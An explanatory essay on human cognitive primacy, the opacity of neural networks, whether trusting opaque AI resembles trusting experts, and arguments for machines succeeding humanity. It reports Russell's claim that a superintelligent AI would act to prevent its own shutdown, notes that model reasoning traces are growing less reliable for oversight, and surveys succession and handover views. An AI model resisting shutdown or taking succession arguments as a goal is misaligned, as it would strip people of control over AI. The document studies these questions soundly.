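# Human cognitive primacy and dependence on technologies people cannot understand

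## What cognitive primacy means, and what it means not to understand a technology

Cognitive primacy is the position of being the most capable thinker. Humans have held it for all of recorded history, and their laws, sciences and governments assume it. Machines now threaten it, though the idea that they might is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave such machines the name that most writers now use. The threat is now more immediate. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence "is starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways".

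People have also begun to rely on processes that nobody can explain. For example, one AI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The philosopher J. M. Durán observes that such algorithms have made problems in chemistry, biology, physics and medicine more accessible to researchers, who nevertheless cannot easily judge the algorithms in the usual way, by relating them to existing scientific knowledge.

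Responses range from welcoming machines as humanity's successors to demanding a limit on machine intelligence. People disagree partly about values and partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use one phrase, such as "staying in charge", to mean being the best thinker, having the final say or understanding what they rely on.

### Capability, authority and understanding

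Decision authority is the power to set goals and to accept or reject what a machine proposes. A group can hold it without being the most capable thinker. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's AI agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale a system up, pause it or deploy it. Turing had already recognized that people could lose cognitive primacy while keeping decision authority. Even if people kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, he wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

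Greater accuracy does not by itself transfer authority to an AI, either. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. This argument about legitimacy leaves open whether people could keep authority over much more capable machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, thinks an off switch would not be enough, because a superintelligent machine pursuing a fixed objective would foresee the switch and act to prevent its use.

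Understanding a technology is separate from having primacy or authority over it. A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at arithmetic, but engineers can explain every circuit in it, so people have lost primacy at that task and kept their understanding. Conversely, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium that way, as Heidari and Mohseni point out. No machine outthought the doctors during that century, and doctors and patients decided when to use the drugs, so they had primacy and authority without understanding what they were relying on.

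### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on a single one. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but is dim in other respects. Similarly, a calculator excels at arithmetic and a search engine at recall, but nobody calls either of them superhuman overall. Kelly also predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better", based on the engineering maxim that improving a machine in one respect means sacrificing performance in another. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

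The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) sharpen the conceptual half of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Any overall intelligence score requires weights for the different abilities, and no set of weights is the correct one. Suppose a machine scores 9 for memory and 3 for planning, while a person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the machine leads 12 to 11, but if planning counts double, the person leads 17 to 15. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", sometimes combining superhuman insight and surprising blunders in the same domain. A system that makes a silly mistake may therefore still have great general ability, while one that scores high on an IQ test may lack it outside such tests.

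Comparing machines and people task by task avoids the difficulty, because a machine that outscores every person on every task comes out ahead under any weighting. Russell makes this reply to Kelly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a formal version in an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines. It calls an AI "supercompetent" when its ability in every productive domain exceeds that of the best human in that domain. It reserves "superintelligent" for an AI that dominates every human profile of abilities and every blend of those profiles.

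Russell also argues that a machine need not outperform humans at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because humans allow it. Pachocki similarly says that AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities to become very useful or very dangerous.

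Current measurements support Kelly's picture of unevenness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. Semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest, while action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (tracking things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was much the same for every system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also expects machine ability to stay uneven relative to human ability. Despite this unevenness, it defines superintelligence by comparing performance on a single problem. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on that problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

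Kelly was right that intelligence is not a single ladder, but wrong that the worry about superhuman machines depends on one. For example, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and rejects "human-level" generality as a yardstick, yet it proposes to measure machines by how fast they learn important new tasks, including tasks outside the human range. Kelly's prediction that no single system will surpass people at everything may hold for some time, but it matters less than it seems to, because humanity can lose cognitive primacy one task at a time. How serious the loss is depends greatly on whether those tasks are like remembering where acorns are buried or like research, strategy and persuasion.

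### Grades of not understanding

"Nobody understands it" can also mean several things. In the mildest case, one person does not know what specialists know. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could work out by hand what their statistical software computes, but they can ask someone who can. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on knowledge or reasoning that one cannot check oneself. When other people have the knowledge, the community still understands the technology collectively.

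Lithium is a harder case because no living person can supply the missing explanation, though research might one day provide it. An even harder case would be a process that no human could ever understand, however long people studied it.

The standard terms come from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process, meaning roughly every element that bears on whether the result is right. This opacity is relative to a person and a time, so it covers both the physicist with the instrument and the doctor with the lithium. A stricter term, essentially epistemically opaque, applies only when X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

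Humphreys thought science had already reached that point. A computer simulation runs through so many steps so quickly that no person or team could in practice retrace them. He distinguished this from the division of labour among specialists, in which no one person follows the whole but together they cover every part. In a growing number of fields, he wrote, there are now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

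*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) identifies a weakness in the definition's phrase "epistemically relevant". If the elements of a climate model are large, such as the state of the climate at each date, there are few of them and scientists can read them off the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed that a process is opaque if people cannot survey all the steps that justify its result, which in practice means that they cannot check it by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow as well. He prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. A graded notion is more useful for deciding what to rely on because it allows one method to be more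 opaque than another.

Opacity can also depend on time. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. A process that experts could reconstruct in a year is then opaque to an official who must act tonight, and for that official's purposes it might as well be essentially opaque.

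The examples of essential opacity show only that a simulation can have too many steps for a person to check, even though each step is arithmetic that a schoolchild could check. Humphreys's definitions do not address the more speculative question of whether there are also ideas that a human could not understand even with a patient teacher and unlimited time.

### Why neural networks are opaque to their makers

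A trained neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is opaque in a way that a climate model is not. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that encode the input pass through many layers. At each layer, the program multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. The last layer's output encodes the answer. A large model has billions of weights or more.

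Engineers write the layout of a neural network's layers, a measure of error and a rule for reducing the error, but no one chooses the individual weights or writes down what each one is for. A program sets the weights through training. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights a little accordingly and repeats the process with more examples an enormous number of times.

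The makers therefore know the training procedure completely and can read every weight it produced, but this tells them very little about why the network gave a particular answer. A climate scientist cannot check every addition in a simulation either, but scientists wrote the equations and know what each part of the program is supposed to represent. No such specification exists for a network. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues on similar grounds that the limits of the person, such as missing technical skill, poor practice or human nature, do not account for all of the opacity of machine learning.

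Pachocki writes that AI "is grown more than designed". Researchers do find small mechanisms inside trained networks, and he compares the work to neuroscience, which has also explained many parts of a brain without explaining what the whole does. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Pachocki writes that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. One of the company's main ways of understanding a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he says this is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports the same trend across the leading companies. These accounts describe networks that are opaque now. Nobody has shown that trained networks will always be opaque to humans, and researchers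 in interpretability, who try to explain a model's outputs by its internal workings, assume that they will not be.

### Knowledge without understanding

An opaque process may still give correct answers. Heidari and Mohseni ask the reader to imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains why. It might provide a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. People would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. They would gain knowledge, since one can get knowledge by taking a reliable source's word, but they would lack understanding, which requires grasping for oneself why an answer is correct.

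Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three parts. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, where necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep exercising the skills involved without depending wholly on a particular AI system. For the vaccine, immunologists would need to be able to explain why it works, notice and argue the point if it did not, and keep making vaccines without the oracle. People can often still comprehend what an AI produces. Heidari and Mohseni expect over-reliance to weaken the other two abilities first. Their loss is easy to miss because a community can keep giving good explanations for years without them.

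No individual has to understand everything, but the members of the community must understand it between them. Those members have to be human, since otherwise a community could count as understanding something that no person understood. One objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding, as the physicists did with their instruments. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers, whereas an AI can take over a task and leave no one who understands it. People also still judged the results they got with earlier tools, but AI can do that too.

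Philosophers who defend opaque methods mostly do not deny the distinction between knowledge and understanding. Durán and Formanek argue that simulations can yield knowledge despite their opacity, and Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge. The disagreement is over whether a society with knowledge but not understanding would lack something it needs. The answer depends partly on how much one values understanding for its own sake. There is also a practical concern, because a system with an excellent record may fail in a new domain, and to find that out people need a check that does not rely on the system itself or on others like it.

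### The main positions

Heidari and Mohseni take a position between people who would automate research as far as possible and people who would give AI little or no place in it. They would let scientists delegate a task to AI only under two conditions. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable humans must continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. A result that fails the first condition could still be used if it is labeled as verified but not understood.

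Others want to limit the machines themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current applications in use. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit needs a measure of relative capability, so Kelly's objection becomes a practical problem for whoever sets the limit.

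Each of the main positions combines a value judgment with a factual claim, which evidence can support or weaken.

| Position | What it recommends | Factual claim on which it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse succession | Let machines replace humanity as the beings that direct the future | Machines will have what makes a future worth having, such as experience, as well as greater ability |
| Accept dependence on proven reliability | Treat an opaque machine like a well-tested instrument | A track record can establish reliability without understanding, and the reliability carries over to new cases |
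| Accept dependence under conditions (Heidari and Mohseni) | Delegate only while people keep collective understanding and decision authority | People can keep their skills and a real power to refuse while better thinkers do much of the work |
| Cap machine intelligence (Scher and colleagues; OpenAI) | Stop or limit the growth of capability | Human authority would not survive a large enough gap in ability, and governments can measure and enforce a limit |
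| Reject dependence | Keep critical work in human hands | Reliance erodes human ability whatever the safeguards, and societies can afford to do without the machines |

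## Philosophical argument: is relying on an opaque machine like relying on an expert?

People who defend reliance on opaque machines often point out that everyone already relies on doctors, engineers and scientists whose reasoning they cannot follow. If that is rational, they argue, relying on a machine with a better record should be too. Whether the comparison holds depends on why it is rational to trust experts.

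### Hardwig's case for trusting experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

Hardwig argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has good evidence for it. For example, the layperson may know that the expert has studied the subject for years. This holds even if the layperson could not do the research, judge its quality or follow the expert's explanation. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

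Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about an illness and self-diagnoses will usually do worse than one who accepts the doctor's diagnosis. The patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is a good one. Asking other doctors helps, but the patient is still relying on experts. Hardwig still allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who seems biased, dishonest or under pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment or admit that the choice has no rational basis.

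Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about another 50, and five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig therefore thinks that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it.

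His argument allows B to rely on C, who relies on A, but only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody took each measurement and could explain how. If nobody can give the reasons for a neural network's answer, it is unclear whether a chain that ends with the network meets this condition.

### Whether opaque machines are a new problem

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that relying on an opaque AI system is different from relying on an expert. Many philosophers of science hold that scientists must trust one another, and they distinguish trust from mere reliance because only trust can be betrayed. It therefore makes sense to trust only someone who can take responsibility. A biologist who cannot check a statistician's work trusts the statistician to be honest and careful, and the scientific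 community supports that trust through training and peer review. Scientists can also rely on instruments, as long as a trustworthy person understands how they work and answers for them. No one can do this for an AI system that nobody understands, so Koskinen calls reliance on it blind.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with a counterexample. AlphaFold2, a neural network built by DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Nobody understands everything it learned in training, but Ortmann thinks scientists may still rely on it if empirical tests have firmly established its reliability for the task at hand and trustworthy researchers carried out those tests properly.

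On this view, the network is an instrument and the experts are the people who tested it. This is a more modest claim than saying that a machine is just another expert. Hardwig's chain then ends with the testers. They cannot explain why a particular predicted structure is right, but they can say how often such predictions matched structures that laboratories had measured. That record is evidence for a new prediction, just as a thermometer's calibration is evidence for its next reading, but only for the kinds of protein and question that the tests covered.

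The general theory behind this reply is computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed for computer simulations. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes one good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Likewise, if a reliable simulation gives one correct result, the next will probably be correct too.

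Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** They see whether differently built models give the same result. One team did this with two simulations of the spread of an influenza-like illness.
- **Past successes and failures.** Methods that work tend to survive, and those that fail tend to disappear.
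- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own.

These sources must be reliable too. For instance, a faulty random-number generator can spoil an otherwise sound simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore require researchers to be able to defend the methods they use to establish reliability, but they leave open where this chain of justification ends. That question matters more now that AI can check results as well as produce them. If people use one opaque system to check another, they still need evidence that the first is reliable. At some point they have to compare the answers with the world by a method they can judge for themselves.

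### Why a good score is not enough

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not establish reliability. Its main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network separated the two groups by their faces, scoring 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised noise.

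The network was reliable by ordinary technical standards, but Durán argues that its output gives nobody a good reason to believe that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to either. He therefore asks for three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound basis in the field's concepts and theories, and acceptance by a community that has debated the results and tried to replicate them.

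This rules out the face classifier, but it also makes the theory more demanding. Durán does not require anyone to understand the network's inner workings, but he does require people who know the subject well enough to see that the task makes no sense. They would find it much harder to judge a machine far ahead of them in a field they barely understood. Durán also doubts that the network would stay as accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. If it would not, the problem may simply be that the test was too narrow, not that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

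A machine can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States by Durán's account, though IBM exaggerated some of its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. The mismatch shows that a good record in one country was not enough to establish the system's reliability in another, though it does not prove that the doctors were right.

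A system can become less reliable over time as the cases it handles gradually stop resembling its training data. Developers usually respond by updating it. Hatherley (2025) argues that these updates create a further kind of opacity. A doctor who has learned where the old version tends to go wrong may not know where the new one does, and the old version's record is only indirect evidence of how well the new one works. Human experts also change, but rarely as suddenly as a system does when it is updated.

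Some philosophers think that even a reliable opaque system cannot give its users knowledge. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, hold that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. They argue that a doctor's belief based on an opaque system fails this test, even if the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. Philosophers also disagree about trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that good inductive evidence is enough for trusting a system nobody can explain, against a critic who thinks its opacity rules trust out. Both disputes are partly about what to call "knowledge" or "trust". A doctor could agree that the system does not provide knowledge and still be right to act on its answer, if nothing better is available.

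### Anaesthesia and lithium

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London discusses the demand that a medical AI system, or the expert using it, be able to justify its recommendations by the causal relationships involved. He objects that medicine itself often fails to meet this standard, for instance when doctors prescribe lithium.

William Morton successfully used ether as a general anaesthetic in 1846. According to *From molecule to oblivion*, researchers presumed for about a century that anaesthetics acted on the fats in cell membranes, and only later turned to proteins. Surgeons therefore operated successfully for generations while relying on a theory that researchers have since largely abandoned. Zhou (2023) writes in *Neural circuits underlying general anesthetics mediated consciousness changes* that the mechanisms are still "not completely understood" after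 more than 170 years of use. More than 300 million patients receive general anaesthesia each year, according to *Windows to Consciousness*.

These cases show that it is sometimes reasonable to rely on something people cannot explain. They give weaker support to relying on opaque machines, partly because anaesthesia is easy to check. An anaesthetist can see within minutes whether a patient is unconscious, and can adjust the dose. If a machine predicts which patients will develop cancer within ten years, it may take ten years to find out whether it was right. Lithium is a closer parallel, since its benefits appear more slowly and doctors need trials to measure them.

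Even so, a drug trial tests one claim, that a certain substance helps people with a certain condition, and the substance then stays the same. A diagnostic machine produces a new claim about every patient, and its developers may replace it next month. Testers therefore have to show that its future answers will be reliable, so the test cases must resemble future cases. A drug also does not replace the doctor's judgment, since a doctor who gives an anaesthetic that nobody understands still decides whether to operate.

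Missing explanations have also caused problems in anaesthesia. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* describes conflicting studies on whether anaesthetics damage or protect the nervous system, and argues that researchers need to understand the mechanisms to resolve the conflict. The drugs' long record of making patients unconscious could not settle the question, because it does not show whether they also cause damage or protect against it.

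Heidari and Mohseni accept the precedent, but they want researchers to keep looking for the missing explanations, starting with findings whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. They would also let scientists hand over the research itself, without trying to understand it along the way, if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, the scientists disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority later. They admit that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works is not available for finding new ones.

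### Whether someone must be able to answer questions

Heidari and Mohseni reject the comparison with experts. When a patient relies on a cardiologist, they argue, a member of the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person, contradict them and hold them accountable. There may be no such person for a machine's output.

This difference may be small for an individual patient. If Hardwig is right, the patient cannot properly judge the cardiologist's answers, so being able to ask has limited value. Experts cannot always give their reasons, either. Koskinen notes that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. A radiologist may spot a tumour at once and struggle to explain how they recognised it.

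The patient benefits mainly because other experts can ask the questions. A second cardiologist can find the faulty assumption in the first one's reasoning and warn everyone who relied on it. Experts can also test an opaque machine and find that it is wrong, but they will have more trouble finding out why, so they may not know which of its other answers have the same fault. Human experts therefore have an advantage over opaque machines, though its size depends on how often a machine makes kinds of errors that testing does not reveal.

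Heidari and Mohseni object to the loss of understanding. The reply does not show that relying on a machine is irrational, and they do not say that it does. They also accept that machines could become accountable, and write that if future AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them membership of the scientific community. Even then, they would want humans to check the systems until people could confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI. Their case about whether to believe a machine therefore depends more on the need for an independent check than on the difference between people and machines.

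### Replacing one's judgment or adding to it

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if a machine has proved more accurate than the doctors who use it, those doctors would have a duty to align their verdicts with the machine's, at least when there are no strong reasons against doing so.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two ways of deferring to AI. One is "AI preemptionism", in which the machine's answer replaces the user's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended this kind of deference to human authorities. The main argument for it is that if a source is right more often than you are, any compromise between its answer and yours will tend to be less accurate than its answer alone. Hardwig similarly thinks laypeople should not make up their own minds about matters on which there are experts.

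Lange rejects preemptionism for AI, partly because a machine's output may fail to account for something the user knows. Users may still assume that it accounts for everything, since the machine is generally successful. They may also struggle to notice when they are relying on a bad source, because AI systems can shape what people read and do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might put users on guard. Lange also argues that a doctor who gives up a reasoned opinion for an unexplained output no longer has any medical reasons for the diagnosis.

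On the "total evidence" view that Lange prefers, the machine's answer is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. The user should normally defer but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the machine.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
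- The user has evidence that the machine plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems have earned even this conditional deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

The two views overlap, since Lange's rule is to defer by default and a sensible preemptionist would also stop deferring to a machine outside its validated domain. The main difference is whether users keep thinking about the case once they have the machine's answer. Lange hopes that continuing to think will help experts keep their skills, but telling doctors to stay alert does not ensure that they will. The fourth exception is also hard to apply to an opaque machine, because the user has to guess what information it used.

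### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when each view gives good advice. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions about patients correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is equally likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong.

The machine and the doctor disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The machine alone is right in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. They therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the machine is right in 14.25 / 18.5 = 77% of those.

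A doctor who always defers to the machine will be right 95% of the time, compared with only 90% for one who tosses a coin whenever the two disagree. This is the kind of loss implied by the track-record argument. The doctor's opinion is still useful, because when the doctor and the machine agree, they are right 99% of the time, so the hospital can save its extra tests for cases where they disagree.

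Preemptionism gives worse advice when there is more evidence to consider. If two such doctors, whose errors are also independent, both disagree with the machine, the machine is right only 37% of the time. The same can happen when one doctor has unusually good evidence. For example, a doctor who knows about an old injury missing from the machine's data might be right 98% of the time in cases like this. Even if the machine is still 95% accurate in these cases, it will be right in only 28% of the disagreements.

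Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the machine's accuracy falls to 60% while the doctor's stays at 85%. Only the machine is right in 9% of cases (0.60 × 0.15), and only the doctor is right in 34% (0.40 × 0.85), so the machine is right in just 21% of disagreements. A doctor who keeps deferring to it will be right 60% of the time instead of 85%.

If the doctor's skill has also fallen to 60%, perhaps through years of relying on the machine, each will be right in half of their disagreements, so the doctor can't tell from a disagreement which of them is right.

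| Machine's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | How often they disagree | Machine right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 18.5% | 77% | 99% |
| 60% | 85% | 43% | 21% | 89% |
| 95% | 60% | 41% | 93% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 50% | 69% |

The doctor's skill also affects whether anyone notices that the machine has got worse. If the doctor is 85% accurate, the rate at which the doctor and machine disagree rises from 18.5% to 43% when the machine gets worse. A hospital could spot this within 100 cases, without knowing the right answer to any of them. If the doctor is only 60% accurate, the rate rises from 41% to 48%, and a difference that small in 100 cases could easily be chance. A rise in disagreement would not show whether the machine or the doctor had got worse, so the hospital would need to investigate, for instance with biopsies.

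These figures depend on the errors being independent. Two identical copies of the machine, given the same data, would make the same mistakes, so their agreement would leave the chance of being right at 95%. If two 95% accurate machines with independent errors agreed, that chance would rise to 99.7%. Most real checks fall in between, because some cases are difficult for both doctors and machines, and machines with similar training may share errors. Seeing the machine's answer first may also sway a doctor. Partly for this reason, Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to form their own interpretation before they consult AI.

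If a machine has proved reliable, people can be justified in accepting its answer over their own, even if nobody can explain it, as long as the case is like those it was tested on. To that extent, relying on an opaque machine is like relying on an expert. But a good record cannot show that new cases are still like the old ones, and the machine may give no sign when they are not, so people need another way to find out. The best check is usually to see what happened, as an anaesthetist can within minutes. When outcomes take years to appear, people who can still do the task well may have to check the machine's answers, so it can be worth keeping up their skills even if the machine is normally better.

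## Ethical arguments for letting machines surpass and succeed humanity

Since before the computer existed, some writers have held that machines should one day direct the future in humanity's place, or at least that people should not resist if this happens. A hospital that relies on an opaque machine for diagnosis still decides what the machine is for, but these writers would let machines make that kind of decision too.

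### From Butler to the accelerationists

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that pocket watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people did the work of natural selection by keeping the machines that served them best. Because people were also making machines ever better at regulating themselves, he wrote, "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He imagined that these successors would be free of jealousy, greed and guilt, and would treat people as people treat horses and dogs. He thought people would probably be better off, because the machines would need them to repair them and build new ones.

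Yet the letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler wrote that if anyone thought this impossible, it would prove that human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had written its chapter on machines only to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

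Later writers have defended the idea of machines succeeding humanity in earnest. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that culture had overtaken genes as the main thing one generation passes to the next, and that machines would soon be able to carry all of culture and improve on it without human help. He thought of these machines as humanity's children. In *Robot* (1999) he urged people to give them every advantage and then bow out.

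The British philosopher Nick Land offered a much bleaker version in the 1990s, describing capitalism and machine intelligence as a single self-reinforcing process that needs humans only temporarily. He wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

Land influenced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that physics favours systems, such as life and markets, that capture and use more energy, and that people should speed the process up. In its founding notes, the movement professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence.

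The most eminent living defender of succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn by trial and error. In his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said people should embrace it with courage and pride. He is also trying to bring succession about. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the lab hopes to build an AI agent that needs only 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

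### Replacement, handover and fast progress

Some of these writers would accept human extinction. In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis imagines aliens who arrive in 10,000 years and find only superintelligent machines. She thinks humanity could still have fulfilled its purpose by building them. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for a series on what would make a "worthy successor", goes further. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

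Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity.

Others want to change humans, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers, rather than replace them with something separate. Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that the usual label hides this group. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) recounts that when an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then explained that he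 wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

"Handover" is a milder form of succession in which people survive, and perhaps live very well, but machines decide where civilisation goes. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found this view common among people working on AI in San Francisco. Her main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, provided people were first satisfied that its aims were good.

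AI companies deny that they want to hand control to machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic favoured ceding some decisions to superintelligent machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that keeping people in control is itself a reason to continue building AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any company has a workable plan for keeping people in control. He considers every alternative to handover at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

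Many accelerationists share Land's enthusiasm for fast progress but want people to stay in charge. The investor Marc Andreessen named Land and Verdon's online persona among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he also wrote in it that all the machines "work for us".

### Whether succession is inevitable

In 2025 Sutton gave the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument:

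1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people whom AI has augmented.

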